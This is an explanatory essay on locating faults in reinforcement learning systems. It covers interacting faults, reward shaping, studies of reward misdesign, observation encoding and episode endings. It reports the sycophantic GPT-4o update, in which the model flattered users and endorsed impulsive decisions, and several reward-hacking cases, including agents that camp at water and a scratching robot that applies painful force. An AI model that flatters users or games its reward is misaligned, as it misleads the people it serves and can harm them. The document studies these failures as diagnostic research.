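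One fault can also mask another. Suppose the program clips rewards and also explores in only 5% of steps. Removing only the clipping doesn't help, because the agent still never reaches the far treasure. Improving only the exploration doesn't help either, because the agent reaches the far treasure but, with clipping, gets no more reward there than at the near one. Success is 0 with both faults, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with neither, so the interaction is $0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = +1$. By the repair definition, this failure has no location, even though the program contains two faults. A developer who tries one change at a time and undoes any that brings no improvement will undo both correct repairs.

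An environment can also hide faults. The encoding that confuses treasures with stones is harmless in the fixed corridor, and the fault shows up only when the far cell varies.

### The cost of testing combinations

Developers usually look for a fault by changing one component at a time. Suppose a developer has four two-way choices in the fixed corridor: clip rewards or not, a far treasure of 10 or 1.5, a discount of 0.99 or 0.9, and 5% random actions throughout or a schedule that starts at 100%. The current program clips rewards, takes 5% random actions throughout, and has the better treasure (10) and discount (0.99). For simplicity, assume every seed behaves as calculated above.

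Testing the current program and four single changes with five seeds each takes 25 training runs, all of which fail. Adding the six possible pairs of changes brings the total to 55 runs, and one pair works. Testing all 16 combinations takes 80 runs, and three combinations work. All three leave out the clipping and use the better exploration schedule, and none combines the small treasure with the low discount. The 80 runs therefore reveal the two faults in the current program and the combination that would break it after those faults are fixed.

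The larger experiment uses its runs efficiently. To estimate a component's average effect, the developer compares the 40 runs with one setting against the 40 with the other, whereas one-at-a-time testing compares five runs with five. If the spread between seeds is the same, the random error is almost three times smaller. But the averages can mislead when components interact. The agent succeeds in two of the eight combinations with a discount of 0.99 and in one of the eight with 0.9, so the lower discount looks mildly harmful overall, although it does harm only when combined with the smaller treasure.

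Runs in Rahtz's project took up to ten hours each. At that rate, 80 consecutive runs would take up to 33 days, and 25 would take up to about ten. Tomilin and colleagues needed 13 minutes per run on a graphics processor, which would bring 80 runs down to 17 hours. Faster simulators help only until developers add more choices, because each further two-way choice doubles the number of combinations. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations, or 5,120 runs at five seeds each. Developers can halve the number of runs by testing a selected half of the combinations. With four choices, they can still estimate each component's average effect from the eight combinations that contain an even number of changes, as long as no three components interact, but they can't tell certain pairs of interactions apart.

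Small interactions are also harder to detect than ordinary differences of the same size. Estimating an interaction combines four averages instead of two, so the estimate has twice the variance. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05, detecting a 5-point interaction requires 32 seeds for each of four versions, or 128 runs, while detecting an ordinary 5-point difference requires 32 runs in total. A developer with five seeds can detect an interaction that switches success on or off but will miss most others.

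### Changing observations and rewards together

Jaswal and colleagues ran an experiment with roughly this two-by-two structure. Their system, LIMEN, used a language model to rewrite the observations, the reward or both in separate searches. Each search tried 30 candidate programs and trained PPO agents with each candidate on three seeds. The baseline used the simulator's raw observations and a reward for success alone. They retrained the best program from each search with ten new seeds to avoid crediting a lucky candidate.

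Success rates on the four harder tasks, in per cent, with the interaction in points:

| Task | Neither changed | Observations only | Reward only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object next to another | 9 | 99 | 19 | 99 | −10 |
| Fetch and place an object across several rooms | 7 | 33 | 1 | 85 | +58 |
| Follow a moving point with a robot arm | 0 | 0 | 70 | 45 | −25 |
| Keep a four-legged robot in place despite pushes | 7 | 7 | 44 | 48 | +4 |

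In the task with several rooms, the baseline most likely scored 7% and the search over observations 33%, because Jaswal and colleagues describe the baseline as failing on every task but the easiest. If these figures were swapped, the interaction would be even larger, at +110. In the task with pushes, the search over rewards most likely produced the 44%, since they describe the robot tasks as limited by the reward. The interaction is +4 whichever single search produced that figure.

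On the fifth and easiest task, picking up an object, every version learned something. The learning curves ended between 55% and 99%, the joint search reached 99%, and Jaswal and colleagues report 100% for the search over observations. Because most versions nearly solved the task, an interaction would be hard to detect.

By the repair definition, the failure in the placing task lies in the observations, and the failure in the arm task lies in the reward. The raw grid observations show the agent a small patch around itself but don't include how the objects lie relative to each other. In the arm task, an agent that seldom or never succeeds gets almost nothing to learn from when only success is rewarded. In the task with several rooms, the two changes interact. New observations alone raised success by 26 points and a new reward alone lowered it by 6, so if the effects added up, changing both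 would give 27%, but it gave 85%. A developer who tested the reward alone would have seen success fall from 7% to 1% and might well have dropped a component that the full repair needed.

The +58 interaction is not a firm estimate. When Jaswal and colleagues repeated the joint search on the grid tasks with five seeds, the results varied much more on this task than on the two easier ones. Two of the five searches found programs with success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stalled below 10%. Using one of the stalled searches in the last column would have made the interaction negative. The ten retraining seeds don't measure this variation between searches, because they only test how reliably a given program trains an agent.

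The −25 in the arm task has a similar weakness. The program from the joint search scored 67% on three seeds during the search, 45% on the ten retraining seeds, and 54% on five seeds in a later robustness test. It is probably worse than the reward-only program, which scored 70%, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Jaswal and colleagues suspect the joint search produced an unnecessarily complicated observation. The search also had to spread the same 30 candidates over two programs instead of one.

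In LIMEN, each search produced its own reward function, so the one in the "both" column differs from the one in the "reward only" column. The figures therefore measure what a developer gains from being allowed to change a component, which isn't quite the interaction between two fixed settings. A stricter two-by-two experiment would measure that interaction by taking the observation program and the reward function from the joint search and also training agents with each of them alone.

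In one of the searches, an early reward function for the four-legged robot gave credit for staying near the starting point only while the robot was upright. A later version gave this credit at all times, and success rose from 32% to 55%. But the later version also gave the agent extra information about its position, so the 23-point gain can't be attributed to either change alone.

All these results hold for PPO with fixed networks and settings. An algorithm that explored more thoroughly might have learned the arm task from the success reward alone. If so, the training algorithm was also a location of the failure. Designers can also tune a reward function to one algorithm and find that another algorithm fails with it.

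### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A combination of changes may have caused a failure in GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. After OpenAI updated it in late April 2025, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the new version on 28 April. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company gave a single cause, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

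Three days after that announcement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account. In this kind of reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

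Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 2.5 points below a frank one, and three changes each raise the flattering reply's score by 1 point. With any one change, the flattering reply is still 1.5 points behind, so someone testing each change alone would find nothing wrong. With any two it is 0.5 behind, and with all three it is 0.5 ahead, so training begins to favour flattery. As with the treasures, the behaviour flips at a threshold, although the contributions simply add up.

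OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, so untested combinations can't be the whole explanation. The combination may have produced the fault, but the model was released with it because none of the evaluations used to make that decision measured sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it based on the other results.

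The evidence for the combined cause is weak. Withdrawing the update removed all the changes at once, which shows that the cause was somewhere in the update but not which changes were responsible. OpenAI says that user feedback in particular can favour agreeable replies, so the new thumbs-up signal might have caused most of the sycophancy with little contribution from the other changes. It also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Its account reports no training runs that leave out one change at a time, which could distinguish the two explanations. If removing the thumbs-up signal alone fixed the problem and removing any other change did not, the first announcement would have been mostly right.

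## Reward design: wrong rewards, rewards that are hard to learn from, and how each hides

OpenAI partly blamed reward signals in both of its explanations for the sycophantic GPT-4o. A reward function can cause a failure in two ways, which need different repairs. It may rank behaviour wrongly, so the behaviour with the highest expected return is not what the designers wanted. Or it may rank behaviour correctly but give such a weak signal that the training algorithm never finds the best behaviour.

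Suppose a robot arm has to press a button within 60 steps and earns 1 for a press and 0 otherwise. If an untrained arm hits the button by accident in one episode out of 10,000, it has a 61% chance of never hitting it in 5,000 episodes, in which case its learning curve stays flat at 0. Now suppose a second arm has the same task, but its reward also subtracts 0.02 for each step of movement to save energy, and reaching the button takes all 60 steps. Pressing the button now earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while standing still earns 0, so the curve climbs from about −1.2 to 0. Neither arm presses the button, and both curves end flat at 0. Training for ten times as long would probably let the first arm learn to press the button, but it would only reinforce the second arm's habit of standing still.

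### Hints that leave the task unchanged

The usual remedy for a weak signal is reward shaping, in which the designer adds a second reward $F$ for signs of progress, such as moving the arm towards the button. A careless hint can turn a reward that is merely hard to learn from into a wrong one, as with the football agent that earned 0.1 per touch. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that hints of one form are always safe:

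$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, for instance minus the distance between the arm and the button. $R + F$ has the same optimal policies as $R$, whichever potential the designer picks.

To see why, add up the discounted hints over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

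Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the starting state. The Q-value of every action in a state $s$ therefore shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the same. The 1999 proof also shows that any hint of another form changes the optimal policy in some environment with some original reward.

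The football agent could touch the ball, step back and touch it again to earn another 0.1. If it were instead rewarded for changes in a potential that rises near the ball, it would lose about as much by stepping back as it gained by approaching, so repeating the cycle would earn it little or nothing.

A good potential can make learning much easier. The three cells in the earlier column have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom. If the designer uses these values as the potential, every move down gives a reward of exactly 0, and every move up gives a penalty: −0.81 from the top cell, −0.171 from the middle and −0.19 from the bottom. The agent no longer needs three episodes to carry the reward back to the top, because it is penalised for each mistake on the same step.

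A bad potential is equally safe in theory. With potentials of 10, 5 and 0, moving up from the middle cell gives a reward of 4 and moving down gives −5. Moving down is still better, with a Q-value of −4.1 against −4.271, and the gap of 0.171 is the same as without shaping. But the agent now has to detect that gap between values about 25 times its size, after its early rewards have favoured moving up. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but not that an algorithm will find one quickly, or at all. And if the original reward ranks behaviour wrongly, the shaped reward does too.

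Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that designers rarely use such guarantees. Of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, they judged that 13 clearly used shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. They studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

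### A reward hack worked through

When an agent earns a high return through behaviour its designers didn't want, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues object that these terms imply the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a case small enough to check by hand. An agent spends 200 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

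One participant in their study, P25, reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to avoid thirst than hunger. P25 chose these rewards per step:

- Hungry and thirsty: −1
- Hungry but not thirsty: 0.3
- Thirsty but not hungry: −0.35
- Neither: 1

The optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in a four-by-four grid, and an agent that keeps drinking never gets thirsty. In 28 steps at the water, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points. A good outing of the same length earns 3.7 points, from nine steps to the food (2.7), ten steps of eating (10) and nine steps back while hungry and thirsty (−9). Most outings earn less, because in 61% of them thirst returns before the agent reaches the food. Over a full episode, the agent at the water earns 60 points and never eats. Its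 learning curve would rise to 60 and stay there, so training would look successful.

Changing the most suspicious number, the 0.3, to 0 doesn't repair the agent, because the penalty of −1 is also too harsh. A good outing then earns 1 point, but an outing cut short by thirst loses about 4 points on average during the walk back, so the agent still does best by staying at the water.

### Thirty practitioners and one grid

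Booth and colleagues gave this task to 30 people who had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. They were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher, from four US universities. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward function, a training algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best configuration. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the other 18 got the four-by-four grid.

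To find out which rewards were wrong, Booth and colleagues replaced the training algorithm with value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy from full knowledge of the environment. They ran it once with the participant's reward and discount factor, and once with a reward of 1 for every step without hunger. If the participant's version led to less success, the cause had to be the reward or the discount factor. Of the 30 submissions, 25 (83%) passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were in opposite corners. More than half the participants had therefore specified a different task from the one they meant to, even though the grid had at most 36 cells.

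According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants, like P25, graded each state by how good it seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all (97%) added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the reward without them.

The study also found that reward functions can be overfit to a training set-up, meaning that one outperforms another there but does worse across a wider range of set-ups. A developer who uses only one algorithm would never see this fault. To measure how common it is, Booth and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores a value for every state and action, to test 5,196 reward functions for the same task. They trained ten agents with each reward function and ranked the functions by how much the agents ate during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again.

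The new rankings were only weakly correlated with the old ones. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Excluding ties, a reward function that beat another at 0.99 also beat it at 0.8 only 53.5% of the time. Tau was 0.11 between the rankings at two learning rates.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For the 107 reward functions written by the participants, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairings of Q-learning, PPO, A2C (an actor-critic method) and DDQN (a variant of DQN). In the most extreme case, agents trained with the same reward function averaged 46 steps per episode without hunger under DDQN and almost none under A2C. An extreme case picked from many is partly luck, so Booth and colleagues repeated it 30 times, and the gap shrank to roughly 28 steps against 3.

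Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfit their reward. The criterion was lenient, since one discarded reward function only had to beat the final one by four steps per episode under any of three standard algorithms. The gap was much larger for P20, who discarded the rewards −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 (in the same order as in P25's list), which gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode under DDQN, and submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, which gave 0.2. Divided by 100, the submitted numbers are close to the discarded ones, and multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is optimal. The submitted reward probably failed because its numbers were too large for DDQN's standard settings, which would make it hard to learn from rather than wrong.

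Overfitting a reward to one algorithm can mislead a developer who swaps algorithms to find a fault. If PPO replaces DDQN and performance drops, PPO may look like the worse algorithm when the drop comes from a reward tuned to DDQN. The same can happen when a researcher removes one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. The study covers only one small task with four numbers to choose, so the percentages may not carry over to robots or games. But the trial-and-error tuning behind them is widespread. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward this way.

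### Comparing two trajectories

Computing an optimal policy directly works for a tiny grid but seldom for a real robot. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, teaches a cheaper test that needs only two trajectories, meaning records of what happened in an episode. In his example, a helicopter learns to land with its engine off, but its landings are bumpier and look less safe than a human pilot's. The developer uses the coded reward function to score one landing by the pilot and one by the agent:

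- If the pilot's landing scores no higher than the agent's, the reward function is wrong, because it fails to favour the better landing.
- If the pilot's landing scores higher, the reward function ranks this pair correctly, and the agent has failed to find behaviour that would have earned it more.

The pilot only has to fly better than the agent. The test requires no further training, so it takes almost no compute compared with the experiments described earlier.

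In the second case, Ng advises working on the reinforcement learning algorithm. But the fault could also be an observation that leaves out the wind, a network that is too small, or a training run that ended too early. The reward function could still be at fault too, since it may rank the two landings correctly but give too weak a signal to learn from. The test detects wrong rewards but doesn't distinguish between these other causes.

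A poor simulator can also cause the failure, so Ng checks for that first in his lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. If the helicopter flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault. Ng compares trajectories only if the helicopter flies badly in both.

The result also depends on how good the agent is when the developer runs the test. With P25's reward and the food nine steps away, an untrained agent that is hungry and thirsty for nearly the whole episode earns close to −200. A human player who makes seven good outings earns about 26, so the reward passes. After more training, the agent finds the water and earns 60, and the same reward fails. A good trajectory can earn more than a bad one even when the highest return comes from behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

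Comparing an expert's return with that of a very weak policy may reveal little about a reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study of language models that write reward functions, tried checking before training whether each function gave a scripted expert a higher return than a random policy. This check rejected none of about 600 candidates, and the researchers eventually dropped it.

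One pair can also be unrepresentative. For speech recognition, Ng recommends applying the test to every error in a sample and counting the results. Developers can do the same with many episodes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward function's preferences match a person's, but warns that it becomes unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect their beliefs.

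If no human demonstration is available, a developer can edit the agent's own trajectory. Knox and colleagues suggest changing it just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, then scoring both versions with the reward function. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably contains a loophole.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Comparing trajectories is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues applied to the driving papers, which date from 2017 to 2020. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the 19 papers closely, often by writing to the researchers.

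| Check | Findings in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward contain unsafe hints? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Does it rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Does it accept a sensible level of risk? | None of 9 did |
| 4. Does it encourage unwanted behaviour that an agent can learn? | No disasters, but one racing car clung to the centre of the track |
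| 5. Does it leave out something that matters, such as passenger comfort? | No count |
| 6. Does it count the same outcome twice, such as crash damage and repair costs? | No count |
| 7. Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| 8. Does the paper fully describe the problem? | Only 1 of 10 did |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Suppose a car earns points in proportion to the distance it covers, up to 100 for the full drive, and loses 10 for a collision. The car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40 and the parked car earns 0, so the reward function ranks the crash above staying parked.

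The third check asks how often a car may crash before the reward function favours leaving it parked. If $p$ is the share of drives that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the undiscounted return. Raise the collision penalty to 150, and a crash earns −100. The break-even point is then $p = 0.5$, so the reward function favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly every second trip. On a 10 km route, that is one collision every 15 km. To demand a million kilometres per collision on the same route, a crash would have to cost about 10 million points.

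Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow about 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers have in the US. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The argument for lenient crash penalties is that the correct reward might be too hard to learn from. An agent that can't yet drive will crash often, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Their paper doesn't test either approach.

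Readers often can't determine from published results why an agent drives badly. Of eight driving papers with shaped rewards examined in detail, only three reported the agents' returns. For the other five, a reader can't tell whether an agent that frequently collided earned a high return, which would point to the reward function, or a low one, which would point to training.

### When the environment changes

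A reward function can work in its training environments and still be wrong elsewhere. Participant P23 in the grid study chose rewards of −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, in the same order as P25's list. When food and water are three steps apart, a good outing earns 11.35 points in 16 steps, while staying at the water for as long earns 8. When they are nine steps apart, a good outing earns 14.05 in 28 steps and staying earns 14. Most of these longer outings fail, so the agent earns more by staying at the water and never eating. If P23 had tested only the three-step layout, the reward would have looked correct.

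In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues suggest treating a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environments the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on maps with paths and grass, with a penalty of 1 point per step on a path and 3 on grass. No training map contains a pond, so water gets the default penalty of 1. On a new map, driving through a pond saves six steps, and the robot gets more reward by taking the shortcut. Any other penalty for water would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot's good record there is no evidence that the designer wanted a low one.

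Inverse reward design infers which true objectives could have led the designer to write this reward for these maps. In the example, the inference leaves open whether water is harmless or ruinous, so a robot that plans cautiously drives around the pond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approximate methods can reduce harmful side effects of badly specified rewards. But a cautious robot may also avoid new things that are harmless.

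Another approach is to look for environments that expose flaws in the reward before the agent is in use. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes environments in which a designer should check and revise the reward. In tests with a simulated designer, it led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. One useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward caused the self-driving car to crash, a failure that a developer who tested only heavy traffic would have missed.

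### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design by revising reward functions based on how the trained policies perform, as in LIMEN. In one example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a method called Eureka wrote eight reward functions for a simulated arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the checks for coding errors, but when PPO trained one policy with each for a million steps, success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Some of that spread may be due to differences between random seeds.

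The study comes from researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh. They built a shared framework, BIRD, so that they could compare such methods with the same training budgets. They tested 30 design choices on nine simulated robot tasks with five seeds each, adding each choice to up to three existing methods. Only four clearly helped:

- using the saved version of a policy that earned the most under its own reward
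- summarising the feedback for the language model
- judging reward functions by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

Most of the others, including many that the researchers had proposed themselves, had small or uncertain effects. Ideas about what improves a reward don't seem to transfer well between tasks and methods, which fits the results from the grid study.

A strong training algorithm can hide the difference between good and bad rewards. The researchers used a modest version of PPO for some of the robot-arm tasks because a stronger algorithm solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. A poor reward function then goes unnoticed until someone uses it on a harder task or with a weaker algorithm.

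Comparing a reward function with a trusted one may not reveal a fault either. BIRD measured how far each generated reward was from the one supplied with the environment, using a distance that first cancels out potential-based shaping. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Across tasks, the distance had almost no correlation with success (between −0.08 and +0.08), and policies could improve without their rewards getting any closer to the supplied one.

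The supplied rewards also have faults. On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, two of the researchers watched clips of 67 learned policies. Nine policies had earned at least 75% of the reward that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. This evidence is limited because most clips had only one rater, 70 of the 73 ratings were the lowest possible score for naturalness, and policies that earned little reward looked unnatural too. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand provide better evidence. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the best learned policies. Neither involved training, so the reward function itself must be at fault for rewarding this behaviour so highly.

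In a task where a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch, one policy also earned at least 75% of the supplied reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, and on this group of care tasks human raters' judgements of the robot's success correlated only weakly with the benchmark's own scores (0.36, compared with 0.78 on simpler arm tasks). Some of the automated methods use a vision-language model to judge such videos. For poor policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as people's ratings were. For the best policies, its average error was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The sample was small, so the difference is tentative, but if it holds up, these methods get their least reliable feedback on the policies they are most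 likely to select.

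## Observation encoding and environment choices that produce or hide faults

Even with a correct reward function, an agent can fail because its observations leave out information it needs, or because its training environment never exposes a flaw in its behaviour. Missing information often produces a flat learning curve that looks like a problem with the training algorithm. When the environment doesn't expose a flaw, the learning curve can look excellent even though the agent fails as soon as its surroundings change.

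### Two states that look the same

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction and has to turn left with parcels for the north depot and right with parcels for the south depot. Both destinations are equally common, and a correct turn earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The programmer has left the parcel's label out of the observation. Researchers call this state aliasing, which means that states calling for different actions produce the same observation. If the robot turns left with probability $p$, its average reward is

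$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5$$

whatever the value of $p$, so no amount of training can lift an agent without memory above 0.5.

An untrained agent that turns at random also averages 0.5, so the learning curve is flat, as it would be with a learning rate of zero. If the junction had a third exit that was always wrong, the curve would climb from 0.33 to 0.5 and stop, as if the agent had stopped exploring too early. If 70% of the parcels went north, the agent would learn to turn left every time and settle at 0.7, which would look like the result of too little training.

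In the log, the same observation and action lead to a reward of 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise. This could mean that the observation is missing the label, but a task with real randomness, such as a slot machine, would produce the same pattern. Adding the label to the observation distinguishes the two cases. If the average reward rises to 1, then by the repair definition the failure lies in the encoding. If the robot saw the label earlier, when it picked up the parcel, a network with memory would also fix the problem, so the network architecture would be a second location of the failure.

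Aliasing also affects standard benchmarks. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that an Atari screen shows only part of the game's state. Most programs repeat each action for four frames and give the agent its last four images together. When Castro varied these two numbers for DQN on five games, with five seeds each, performance changed considerably. If researchers compare two algorithms using different frame settings, the settings may therefore account for the difference in results.

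### Badly scaled and outdated values

An encoding can contain all the right information in a form that is hard to learn from. In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025) trained agents to fly a small spacecraft around another one and inspect it. The small craft can be hundreds of metres from the other, but its starting speed is at most 0.3 metres per second. If a network's initial weights were all 0.1, a position of 80 metres would contribute 8 to the next layer and a speed of 0.3 would contribute 0.03, so speed would barely affect the network's output. Hamilton and colleagues divide positions by 100 and multiply speeds by 2, which turns the 80 and 0.3 into 0.8 and 0.6.

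Scaling can also create aliasing. If a programmer capped the scaled positions at 1, a craft 100 metres away would look the same as one 700 metres away. The program would still run without an error, as Rahtz's did without normalisation.

How much harm an outdated observation does depends on how fast the environment changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for naming the current colour of a light but receives the colour from one step earlier. If the light is randomly red or green on every step, the agent averages 0.5. If the light keeps its colour 90% of the time, the agent averages 0.9, and at 99% it averages 0.99. The delay is the same in all three cases, but it is harder to notice when the light changes slowly. A developer who tested only with the slow light would discover the fault only when somebody made the light change faster. Such a delay could come from a sensor or from the code that passes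 observations from the environment to the training program.

### A sensor that made agents worse

Hamilton and colleagues tested whether extra measurements help an agent in their inspection task. The inspected craft is a sphere with 99 points on its surface, and the agent has to see each point while it is sunlit. All agents received their position and speed. Three optional sensors gave the number of points inspected so far, the angle of the sun, and the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points. The team trained ten PPO agents with each of the eight possible sensor combinations and evaluated each agent over 100 episodes. An episode counts as a success if the agent inspects all 99 points. Fuel use is the total change in speed that the thrusters produce, in metres per second. The figures are averages over the middle half of the results.

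| Other sensors | Success without count | Success with count | Fuel without count | Fuel with count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 4% | 13.6 | 56.3 |
| Sun angle | 16% | 0% | 8.2 | 52.8 |
| Direction | 58% | 28% | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Sun angle and direction | 71% | 48% | 3.2 | 5.2 |

The count lowered the success rate in all four rows, although it was accurate and relevant to the task. One possible explanation is the reward function's fuel penalty, which started at 0.001 per metre per second and rose during training only while agents were inspecting more than 90% of the points. An agent that always met this condition would reach the full penalty of 0.1 after about 3 million of the 5 million training steps. Agents with only the count ended up inspecting about 90 of the 99 points, so their penalty may have stayed low for most of training, leaving them little reason to save fuel. Agents with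 the same reward code could therefore train with different rewards. But a low penalty can't easily explain why the count agents missed so many points, because agents with only the sun angle also inspected about 91 points and used a seventh of the fuel.

The sun angle interacts strongly with the direction sensor. Adding the sun angle alone cut success from 83% to 16%, but adding it for agents that already had the direction sensor raised success from 58% to 71%. By the earlier formula, the interaction is 71 − 16 − 58 + 83 = +80 points. A developer who tested the sun angle alone would have discarded it, even though the agents with the highest reward used it together with the direction sensor.

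Those agents earned a reward of 9.3 per episode. The agents without extra sensors succeeded more often but earned 8.0. They used four times as much fuel, and when they failed, they usually missed only one point. Which set of observations looks faulty therefore depends on whether the developer measures success or reward.

Hamilton and colleagues trained another 30 agents, for a total of 110, to test whether performance depends on measuring positions relative to the inspected craft or to the agent's own. Success rates stayed between 63% and 74%. Converting the agent's position from one to the other only requires reversing its sign, which a network can easily learn. They expect a larger effect for a craft that also has to control its rotation.

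### When extra information helps

In other tasks, redundant observations have helped. Wolgast (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, studied agents that adjust generators and other equipment in a simulated power grid to lower costs without exceeding limits on voltages and line loads. An agent could in principle work out the voltages and line loads from the power flowing in and out at each node. Wolgast used an optimiser to search over 15 design choices, with 100 designs for each of five tasks and three seeds per design. Designs that included voltages and line loads in the observations were more common among those that best respected the limits, perhaps because the limits apply to these quantities. This result could be due to chance, since 15 choices and four criteria make 60 tests, and about three of them would pass a 5% threshold by chance alone.

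Wolgast also found that designs optimised for one training algorithm didn't fully carry over to another. Booth and colleagues found a similar problem with the reward functions in their grid study.

For walking robots, the effect of removing an observation can depend on the body. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), Reda, Tao and van de Panne removed the signals that show which parts of a simulated robot are touching the ground. This lowered the final return of Ant, a four-legged robot, but not of three robots with fewer points of contact. *Observation Space Matters* (2020) found that such signals didn't speed up learning in its tests, while the robot's height and a record of its past actions did. Both papers warn that their results may not apply to other problems. A developer can't tell from a list of observations which ones are harmful, so they have to train agents with and without them, or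 automate the search as Jaswal and colleagues did.

### How an episode ends

An episode can end because of an event in the task, such as a robot falling over, or because a timer runs out. Developers often use timers to restart agents frequently and give them more varied experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows why a program shouldn't treat these endings alike.

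Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it never falls, being upright is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

The bootstrapped target for each step should be $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. If the program treats the timer as a true ending, it drops the second term, and the target for the last step is 1. In the earlier column of three cells, the program made the opposite mistake because a flag was missing, and it added future value after the agent had left through an exit.

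If the upright robot looks the same on every step, the network receives mostly high targets and occasionally a target of 1 for the same observation, and learns an average. With a time limit of $T$ steps, one step in $T$ has the wrong target, and the estimate settles at

$$V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99\,(1 - 1/T)}$$

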